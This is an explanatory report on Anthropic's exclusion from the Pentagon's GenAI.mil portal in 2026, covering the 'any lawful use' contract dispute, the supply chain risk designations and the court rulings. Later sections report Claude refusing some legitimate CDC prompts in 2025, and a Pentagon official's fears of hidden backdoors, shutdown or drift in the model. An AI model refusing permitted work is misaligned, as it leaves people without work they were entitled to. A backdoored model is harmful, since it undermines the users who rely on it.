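# Anthropic's absence from the Pentagon's GenAI.mil expansion of August and September 2026

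## What the Pentagon added to GenAI.mil, and what it left out

GenAI.mil is an internal website that gives US Department of Defense staff access to commercial AI models. Soldiers, civilian employees and contractors log in from work computers to use chatbots that run in a secure government environment and can take sensitive material. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened the site in December 2025 with one model, Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, a version of the Grok model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

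The Pentagon did not add Anthropic's model, Claude, to GenAI.mil, although officials had said in December that it would. By August Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court. They had fallen out early in the year because the Pentagon wanted contract terms that let it use Claude for anything the law allows, and Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

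### The portal and its first nine months

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, unveiled GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025. He said that 3 million employees, troops and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of that week, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). That figure is the number of people allowed to log in, which requires a common access card, the military's standard identity card, and a connection to the unclassified network, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), published by the Pentagon's own news service. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the workforce by email that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day".

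Early users mostly did office work. Service members interviewed for *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, an article in the trade outlet DefenseScoop, described drafting award packages, emails, memorandums and performance reviews, and one infantry corporal had written entire operating procedures with the chatbot's help. Others complained that they had received little training, and a defense official said people were "furious" that the site could do less than NIPRGPT, an older military chatbot that was being phased out.

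GenAI.mil's security rating determines what data staff may enter. The Pentagon rates cloud systems by "Impact Level", and it certified every tool on the site at Impact Level 5 (IL5), according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). IL5 covers controlled unclassified information, which the government keeps from the public but has not classified as secret or top secret. Even so, the Pentagon told users not to upload personal data. Classified work runs on separate networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7. IL5 approval applies to the computing environment and the data allowed in it. It does not establish whether a model is accurate or suits a particular task, as eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026) pointed out.

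More than half of the eligible people have tried the site. Michael counted 80,000 AI users in the department in December 2025 and 1.5 million people on GenAI.mil by June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. On 31 August the Pentagon gave the total as over 1.7 million. But Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, had already cited 1.7 million in early July, according to Edwards (2026), so either enrolment had slowed sharply over the summer or the Pentagon was using an old number. These are counts of unique users, so they include anyone who logged in once in December and never came back.

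The Pentagon's promise to add Claude to GenAI.mil was informal. Its launch release called Gemini the first of "several frontier AI capabilities" and named no others. Michael confirmed the same day that other companies' models would follow. At that point the Pentagon had contracts with four AI developers (Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic), each worth up to $200 million. Officials who had used the site told DefenseScoop that its navigation panel showed Grok, ChatGPT and Claude as coming soon.

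Claude's place on the portal already looked doubtful by the second week of February. On 9 February the Pentagon announced that it would add ChatGPT, and Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) noted that this left Claude as the only one of the four models without a slot. The outlet guessed that Claude might be next, but a Pentagon official said only that a fourth model might "potentially" arrive and declined to say whether it was probable. President Trump publicly told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February, more than two weeks later, so his order does not explain the official's caution, though private talks with the company may.

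The two models that did arrive, Grok and ChatGPT, took months to deploy. The Pentagon gives 31 August as Grok's launch date. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials had signed an agreement for Grok around the time of the platform's December launch but had announced no deployment since. Breaking Defense, which described Grok as live in February, therefore seems to have been mistaken. Work on the military version of ChatGPT also began in February. In June an OpenAI official expected to deploy it in early July, but it went live almost two months later than that. Meanwhile, the Pentagon added two newer Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, in April, according to Salcedo's *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (2026).

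A former defense official who had taken part in such tests explained the delay to Nextgov. Engineers first have to build the environment, which means finding the computing power, tracking users and their individual security conditions, compiling the data the model will draw on, and anticipating what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, builds the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

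### The announcement of 31 August

The Pentagon issued separate press releases for the two products on Monday 31 August. Most of the coverage followed on Tuesday 1 September, so the expansion is often dated to September.

The Department of War described ChatGPT Mil as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work" in planning, policy, logistics and administration. It offers chat, file handling, projects for grouping related material, and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up with standing instructions for recurring tasks. In DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave filling out travel forms as one example of its use. The same person said the portal was running version 5.4 Terra of OpenAI's model, with 5.6 Terra to follow soon.

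The Department of War listed Grok for Government's features as three reasoning modes (Auto, Fast and Expert), customizable workspaces, projects that persist between sessions, and "playbooks" that let an office save and reuse its know-how. It again suggested using the tool for desk work, namely market research for military buyers and supply-chain management for logisticians.

The Pentagon credits Grok for Government to "Starshield AI". Starshield is SpaceX's secure satellite network for government customers, as Gizmodo's *US Military Rolls Out Custom Versions of ChatGPT and Grok for ‘Warfighters’* explained. Musk merged SpaceX and xAI earlier in 2026, and some reports now call the AI business SpaceXAI. Grok for Government is therefore an xAI model under a SpaceX government brand. SpaceX and xAI did not answer DefenseScoop's questions about it.

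Nothing on either list of uses looks much like surveillance or autonomous weapons, the subjects of the dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov in background conversations that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat, but those officials were unnamed and expressed only a preference. The Pentagon has been less forthcoming on the record. For *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*, a NOTUS reporter asked whether staff could use the new tools for intelligence analysis, targeting or decisions about force. A Pentagon official replied that the tools hold IL5 certification but did not address those uses. The Pentagon's list of uses for ChatGPT Mil also includes "planning", which could cover many activities.

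The three-model line-up appears to have held since then, as no report of a further addition or removal had surfaced by early December 2026. The fullest later account of using the portal is *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), published on 11 September. One official quoted there, who pays for Claude at home, said they could do work in 20 minutes on a home computer that would take four hours on government systems. The official complained less about which models the Pentagon had picked than about how little they connect to. GenAI.mil offers no API, the interface that lets other software call a model directly, and it cannot work inside an email inbox. The official also said they could not build agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim in May that users had deployed "hundreds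 of thousands of agents" on the platform (DefenseScoop, 2026), but the official may have meant agents that can act in other systems.

### Explanations for Claude's absence

The Pentagon did not mention Anthropic in either release. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article for the Pentagon's news service, Lopez told staff that they could now get "a first, second and third opinion", but did not mention Anthropic's model either.

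Reporters all connected Claude's absence to the contract dispute, but only DefenseScoop directly said the dispute was the cause, writing that it "derailed plans to add Claude to the platform". DefenseScoop named no official as its source, but it had covered the portal since launch day and had reported the original plans from people who could see the site. In Fortune, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) called Claude "notably absent" and then described a falling-out that became public in January, when Hegseth criticized AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Gizmodo observed that Claude was now the only major model missing and then recounted the failed talks, without explicitly linking the two. eWeek was the most careful. Under the heading "The Anthropic factor", it described the dispute as a backdrop to the expansion and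 said only that Claude "remains absent".

DefenseScoop's version is probably right. The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic, the site advertised Claude, and the other three companies in the same position were all added to the portal. No report gives a technical reason for the difference, and Claude was already running in the Pentagon's classified systems, which have stricter security requirements.

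The nearest thing to an official comment came from an unnamed official, who answered DefenseScoop's questions that day by saying that the Pentagon would continue to "build an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". The Pentagon also spoke of "eliminating vendor lock" in its Grok release. Vendor lock is dependence on one supplier so deep that leaving becomes slow or expensive. Avoiding it is a sensible reason to add ChatGPT and Grok, since GenAI.mil had run on Google's models alone for almost nine months. It doesn't explain leaving Claude out, because a fourth supplier would have reduced the dependence further.

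The phrase may have had more to do with another part of the Pentagon. Of the four companies, only Anthropic had its models in the classified workflows when the dispute began. In May, when the Pentagon announced classified AI deals with other firms, it also promised to avoid vendor lock. A Reuters story, published by ARY News as *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, described this as a likely reference to overdependence on Anthropic or other dominant providers. Michael similarly argued to reporters on 10 September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of any quarrel with Anthropic, because the lead in AI changes hands every month. This is a sensible argument for having several suppliers, but it doesn't justify excluding one of them.

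The Pentagon had legal grounds for leaving Anthropic out. It had designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. In federal purchasing, that label means someone might use a supplier's products to sabotage or subvert government systems, and it lets the government exclude the supplier. Officials typically apply it to foreign companies. On 27 August, four days before the expansion, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), a law that applies only to the Pentagon. The designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713) was still in force.

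Most of the coverage missed this second designation. DefenseScoop, Fortune and eWeek reported the judge's ruling but not the second designation, which makes Claude's continued absence look like defiance of a court. Gizmodo mentioned that Anthropic had another case pending in Washington, but not that it concerned a separate designation. Michael said at a conference on 10 September that the company remained a supply chain risk because the Washington court had not suspended the second designation. He was answering a question about the lawsuits, not GenAI.mil, so he did not give a reason for the portal's line-up.

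Claude could not have been on the site by Monday 31 August, even if a ruling the Thursday before had removed both designations and the Pentagon had wanted Claude back. ChatGPT needed about six months of building and testing before it went live, and no report describes comparable work on a version of Claude for the site.

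## How the talks over Claude on GenAI.mil broke down

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the terms for putting Claude on GenAI.mil. When they began discussing it in the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told the company that it would have to drop every restriction on how the military could use the model. Anthropic dropped all but two. By 4 March 2026, President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and the Pentagon had formally named the company a supply chain risk, but the Pentagon's negotiator was still emailing Anthropic about contract language.

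The fullest account of the talks is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the 27 August ruling in which the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the Section 3252 designation. The judge presented the events as undisputed except where noted. Many of the facts come from declarations that Anthropic filed, so the chronology relies on the company's version of events, though the government could have contested them and mostly did not.

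### Anthropic's standing before the dispute

US intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used the platforms of Anthropic's partners to access Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers. Defense contractors built Claude into some of the products they sold to the government.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon office that clears companies for classified work, vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorized Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5. GenAI.mil opened about six months later, so Claude already had the rating that the portal requires.

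In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement, one of four contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to develop workflows for AI agents, but the Pentagon did not specify the missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). A month later Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA) announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

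Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and both limits were in force throughout this period. The policy was looser than Anthropic's commercial one. As of January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some kinds of intelligence collection. Anthropic could rely only on the contract, because it could not enforce the policy technically or see directly how the military used the model.

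The district court found that the Pentagon had not treated these restrictions as a security risk, and had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026. The government's lawyers later cited one complaint from 2025, that the ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and the judge saw nothing to suggest that the agency was unhappy with the result.

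### The demand for "all lawful uses"

When the GenAI.mil talks began, the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing it, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Neither side seems to have been worried about the portal's ordinary work, and the judge's chronology includes no task on GenAI.mil that either limit would have blocked. The Pentagon wanted a general principle, which Anthropic first had to accept or refuse in these talks.

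Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated directly with Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the GenAI.mil launch, exchanging emails and draft contract terms from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Anthropic's leaders also met Pentagon officials on 4 December, and the two sides still disagree about what Anthropic offered around that time. Michael wrote in a court declaration that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to call the company "in real time" whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits.

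Press accounts describe a similar argument. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Michael asked Amodei in early December what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them, and that the answer outraged him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the two sides gave "starkly different accounts" of a discussion about a hypothetical nuclear strike, which may well have been the same conversation. Michael later told Pirate Wires, an online publication, that Anthropic kept reserving the right to decide the hard cases itself. He recalled telling the company, "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department."

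The judge instead read Michael's declaration as showing that Anthropic had been offering a way around its own limits, and that Michael had taken the offer as a claim to the right to approve military operations. A phone call for permission is consistent with both readings. But an exception that depends on someone answering the phone is of little use if a missile is minutes away, so Michael's irritation is easy to understand.

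GenAI.mil opened five days after the December meeting and still listed Claude as coming soon. Michael may have expected a deal, or the site's builders may have been following the original plan.

### The emails of January and February

The talks then stalled for several weeks, partly because Amodei fell ill in December, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). During that time Hegseth made a compromise harder by ordering, in a memorandum of 9 January, that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Until then Michael had been asking a single company for the term, but now any limit he conceded to Anthropic would have broken a department-wide rule. The rule also helps to explain why the Pentagon was noncommittal in February about adding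 a fourth model to the portal.

Michael wrote to Amodei on 14 January, hoping that they were "closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei replied the next day and explained in detail the guardrails he wanted. He wrote that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the military ran operations, and that the proposals came from what the company knew about its models' failures. He gave different reasons for the two limits, but in both cases he thought Claude was not safe for the work. More than once he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

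Michael replied that Amodei's position was "just not workable" and that the two sides had "one more chance to align on core principles" before parting (Dellinger, 2026, *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*). He also rejected any distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, which ruled out one possible compromise. Amodei objected that a promise to stay within the law would not settle the surveillance question, because US law permits some domestic surveillance.

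Dellinger's headline calls these emails tense, while the judge described the private negotiations as "staid and respectful". The quoted passages fit the judge's description better, because the two men were blunt about their disagreement but kept exchanging drafts. Dellinger also noted that Michael had held stock in xAI, whose Grok was due to appear on the same portal. That is a conflict of interest, but nothing in the emails shows that it affected his position, which was also Hegseth's written policy.

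The public argument was much rougher. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Unnamed officials were briefing reporters at the same time. In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the coverage and wrote of "noise", and Amodei objected to remarks by "senior administration officials".

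Suspicion grew after an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation, which Michael took as a challenge to that use. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) identified the vendor as Palantir and the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael described the incident as the moment when defense leaders realized how much they depended on Anthropic and that they could lose access. Before the government took any action against the company, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its tools in the operation.

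Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted a senior administration official on 15 February as saying that the Pentagon was considering a complete break with Anthropic. It also reported that the Pentagon was pressing all four of its AI suppliers for the same terms. That night Amodei wrote to Michael to follow up on a recent meeting. He opened in a conciliatory tone, saying he thought some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026).

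### The ultimatum of 24 February

Hegseth took over the talks from Michael on Tuesday 24 February and met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he told them that the Pentagon had many other vendors, that none of them had raised such concerns, and that none would ever hold a veto over it. He did not describe Anthropic's models as unsafe, insecure or open to tampering.

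He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

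The Daily Beast reported that Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. They were if both were meant as assessments of security risk, but they were compatible as bargaining tactics, because Hegseth wanted the model without the conditions and was looking for any way to get it. An official told Axios, "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them".

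The Pentagon sent new contract language that week, and Amodei told Michael on 26 February that it seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Anthropic made the complaint public the same day, saying the supposed compromise contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). Neither quotation includes the disputed wording, so it is hard to judge from them how much the Pentagon had conceded. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, had already posted that the company had until 5:01 p.m. on Friday and that the Pentagon would not let any company dictate its operational decisions.

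In his statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation but could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Michael responded on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the US military himself.

The two sides were still talking on Friday afternoon. The last obstacle was reportedly that the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude to analyze bulk data about Americans, such as search histories, location records and card payments. If so, the talks ultimately failed over surveillance rather than weapons.

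### The two directives of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to strong-arm the Pentagon into obeying its terms of service. Agencies that already used its products, including the Pentagon, would have six months to phase them out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic, with civil and criminal consequences, if it did not help during that period. The district court called this post the Presidential Directive.

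Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later. In what the court called the Hegseth Directive, he accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking a veto over military operations. He repeated that the Pentagon must have unrestricted access to the company's models for every lawful purpose. He then did three things:

- He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.
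- He barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.
- He required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, until it could move to "a better and more patriotic service".

The ban on commercial activity was the broadest restriction. As worded, the post would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from paying for Claude to run its customer service. Trump had told the government to stop buying from Anthropic, but Hegseth was telling private firms to stop dealing with it even on work unrelated to the military. The legality of both orders became the main subject of the San Francisco case.

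Federal agencies began cutting off access that same day. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown, accepting the "any lawful use" language (Fortune, 2026).

### The designation and the "very close" email

Hegseth had announced the designation before his staff did the paperwork. Michael wrote the four-page memorandum giving the reasons (the Michael memo) on Monday 2 March. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and the chief information officer then recommended the designation, and Hegseth signed it on 3 March. Anthropic received his letter the next day. The designation took effect immediately and had no end date, and the company had 30 days to appeal. The separate designation under Section 4713 was also dated 3 March.

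The letter, which cited Section 3252, was much narrower than the post on X. The government's lawyers later told the court that the letter barred Anthropic from procurements involving national security systems, as a contractor or subcontractor. The law's examples of such systems include those used for intelligence, command of forces and weapons. An unclassified website for drafting emails and performance reviews is not obviously a national security system, so the letter alone may not have kept Claude off GenAI.mil. But on 5 March the chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products off all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

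Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, two days after he wrote the memo and one day after Hegseth signed the designation. He had gone through Amodei's latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers, and that morning he emailed Amodei, thanked him for sending it quickly and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He seems to have attached revised contract language, and he added that he was running out of time.

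In the memo, Michael had called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an "unacceptable national security threat". The district court found the email "difficult to square" with those descriptions. Michael was offering to sign a contract with a company he had just described as a possible source of hidden backdoors, and new contract terms would not have made a backdoor any less likely. The email's friendly tone may mean less, because a negotiator may say a deal is close to get one last concession.

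Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported on 5 March that Amodei had resumed talks with Michael. But Michael posted that same day that there was "no active" negotiation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

A leak may have ended the talks. On 4 March the technology news site The Information published an internal memo in which Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about the deal as "straight up lies". He also accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of "dictator-style praise to Trump". Fortune reported that Amodei apologized, but the memo was unlikely to encourage Michael. The timing is the only evidence for this explanation. Hegseth had already called his decision final, and he could have stopped a deal with or without the leak.

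### Attempts to revive a deal

Anthropic sued on Monday 9 March. Within hours, Michael told an interviewer that the lawsuit would not change the Pentagon's mind and that he did not expect it to settle the dispute, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026).

Some people on both sides still wanted a deal. Axios reported on 26 March that many of those at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been "within inches" of one and wanted to restart the talks quietly. Some officials also wanted Claude for warfare and cyber defense. The ideas discussed included a compromise on the contract's wording and a donation by Anthropic to Trump Accounts, the government-backed savings accounts for children. Brad Gerstner, an Anthropic investor who had helped to design the accounts, was a possible go-between. But a person familiar with Hegseth's thinking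 told Axios that unless Anthropic accepted any lawful use, "there isn't anything to talk about".

The San Francisco judge temporarily blocked the directives and the Section 3252 designation the same day. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, so it gave Anthropic no way to insist on a place on the portal.

The government resumed discussions with Anthropic in April, but about a different product: Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic had briefed officials on the model, and on 17 April Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials about working together on it. According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos. These contacts show that the administration was willing to work with Anthropic where it wanted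 the technology badly enough, but they don't show any movement on the two limits or on GenAI.mil.

The Pentagon had not softened its public position by September. Michael posted on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on the company, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. After losing in the Washington appeals court on 25 September, Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

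## The Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic

The Pentagon makes two claims against Anthropic. The first is that a supplier should not limit what the military may lawfully do, so the Pentagon should refuse to buy a model with such limits. The second is that Anthropic became a danger to military systems by insisting on its limits. Officials usually make both claims together, but the case for refusing to buy Claude is much stronger than the case for calling Anthropic dangerous.

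### The veto argument

Pentagon officials object mainly to Anthropic making military decisions. In his post of 27 February, Hegseth wrote that the fate of the armed forces is for the president and the American people to decide, "not unelected tech executives". Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

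The argument is roughly that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Congress passes the laws on surveillance and war, the president commands the forces, and voters can replace both, but nobody elected Amodei. Americans who want to stop the military from using AI in some way can press Congress for a ban, which would bind every supplier. A company that writes the ban into its own terms of service is setting national policy by itself. This objection holds even if Anthropic's two limits are wise, because another supplier could use the same power to impose foolish ones.

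The Pentagon's case gets stronger once the military depends on the product. Trump and Hegseth each allowed up to six months for replacing Claude, which suggests how hard it would be to change models during an operation. If a commander and Anthropic disagreed then about whether a use counted as mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, the commander would have no quick alternative.

"Veto" is too strong a word for what the contract gave Anthropic, because the company had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. A commander who crossed one of the limits would have broken the contract but kept a working model. The limits did constrain the Pentagon, though, because it can hardly plan operations on the assumption that it will break its contracts.

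### The "any lawful use" policy

Hegseth turned the principle into a rule on 9 January, in a six-page memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Most of the memorandum is about speed. He described military AI as a race and wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He told his commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend).

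Under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July.

There is a practical case for a single standard clause. The Pentagon was buying from at least four AI developers and hoped to update their models constantly. If each developer had its own list of forbidden uses, staff would have to know each model's restrictions, which could change with every release.

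The memorandum also helps explain why the Pentagon fought over this clause when the product was a website for office work. Hegseth named seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil, which he wanted to extend to "all classification levels", and a network of AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). The same contract rule covered both projects, so an exception for GenAI.mil would have set a precedent for the battle-management agents.

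Hegseth applied the rule to every supplier and did not name Anthropic. That makes it look less like a vendetta, although the Pentagon had already been arguing with Anthropic about this term for months. Under the memorandum, a company that refuses the clause doesn't get the contract, but Hegseth attached no other penalty and wrote nothing about treating such a company as a supply chain risk.

"Lawful" is a looser standard than it may sound, because it leaves out the Pentagon's internal rules. Hegseth ordered his AI office to make all existing AI policy consistent with the memorandum. He also told Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute. The officials who want to use a model can therefore relax many of the rules on using it. The accountability argument still holds, because those officials answer to the president and Congress and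 Amodei does not, but it depends heavily on Congress having already passed the right laws.

Hegseth also ordered program managers to reduce dependence on suppliers by building AI systems from parts they could replace quickly without the main contractor's help. If the Pentagon had finished that work, a dispute over Anthropic's terms would have been much less urgent.

### How the Michael memo gets from a contract to a threat

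Hegseth told lawmakers in March that his decision to designate Anthropic was "based in part on a risk analysis", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the four-page Michael memo was the only analysis behind the designation.

Michael began with the veto argument. By insisting on terms stricter than the law, he wrote, Anthropic was seeking to "grant itself an operational veto", and he claimed that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk in Section 3252. He then described how a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an "unacceptable national security threat". He gave four reasons for the change:

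1. Anthropic insisted on terms of service that would restrict the Pentagon more than the law does.
2. During the talks, it claimed a role in approving operational decisions.
3. It used the talks for its own publicity and grew hostile in the press.
4. While military operations were under way, its leaders questioned a use of Claude that its contract with a prime contractor clearly allowed.

None of these acts was sabotage or attempted sabotage, so the memo's case also depends on the inference that a company willing to do them openly might tamper with its model in secret. Michael raised the possibility of hidden backdoors, a mid-operation shutdown and a gradual "drift" in the model's behavior. The government's lawyers later made a simpler argument in court, that Anthropic's conduct had lost it the Pentagon's trust and that a supplier of opaque software whom the Pentagon cannot trust is a substantial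 risk. They also asked the judge to defer to the Pentagon, because predicting such risks is its job.

Anthropic's behavior is poor evidence that it would sabotage a weapons system, even though security officials often have to act on suspicion because proof of sabotage would come too late. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it, and the judge read that as a description of covert acts. She found that the government had not explained why Anthropic's open insistence on its terms led it to fear that the company would poison its models. A company planning secret sabotage would have had good reason to sign the Pentagon's clause and keep its access, but Anthropic publicized its objections and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

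By both courts' accounts, the designation began with the contract. In an order of 8 April, the Washington appeals judges traced the "impetus for the determination" to Anthropic's refusal, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

### The three incidents

The government cites three incidents to support its distrust of Anthropic. Michael detailed them in two court declarations, dated 17 and 24 March, after Anthropic sued.

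The Pentagon's most useful allegation is that Anthropic, at the meeting of 4 December 2025, demanded a phone call before any exception to its limits. Michael relied entirely on this when he wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role. The judge found no evidence that the company had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself. A demand for a standing approval role should also have come up in the three months of emails that followed. Still, a supplier that grants exceptions case by case is making operational decisions in those cases, even if it means to be helpful. Michael's objection to the proposal was fair, but it concerned only a contract term.

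The second incident is an Anthropic executive's question about Claude's use in an operation, reportedly the Venezuela raid. Michael stressed that the contract plainly allowed the use. If so, the two limits were not at issue, and the Pentagon could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would start objecting to other uses as well. But the district court could not tell from the evidence what worried the executive, which might have been the operation's ethics or legality, or whether Claude was good enough for the task. The question is weak evidence that Anthropic planned to interfere, because Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei had already disclaimed any objection.

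Claude did, however, decline to do government work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and the government's lawyers brought this up repeatedly. The strongest form of the argument is that a developer's safety measures can stop a model from doing legitimate work, and that a refusal that merely annoys a health agency could be disastrous in combat.

However, the commercial model the CDC was using has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block activity Anthropic considers harmful. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The judge found nothing to suggest that the agency thought Anthropic had caused the refusals maliciously, or even carelessly. The episode is a good reason to test a model on the work it will do and to buy the version made for that work, but it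 is very weak evidence about Anthropic's loyalty.

### Supporters outside the government

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, has argued the Pentagon's case more carefully than the Pentagon's own officials. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, granted that the San Francisco judge was right that invoking "national security" does not end judicial review, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objected that Anthropic wanted to profit from being built into military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI argued that a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage".

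This version drops the weakest part of the Michael memo, since Thayer doesn't need to show that Anthropic would ever tamper with anything. But it makes the legal problem harder, because Section 3252 is about sabotage and subversion by an adversary. The risk Thayer describes could be real and still fall outside the law. It is also very common, since almost any software company can withdraw a product or change its terms, and few people would call all of them threats to national security.

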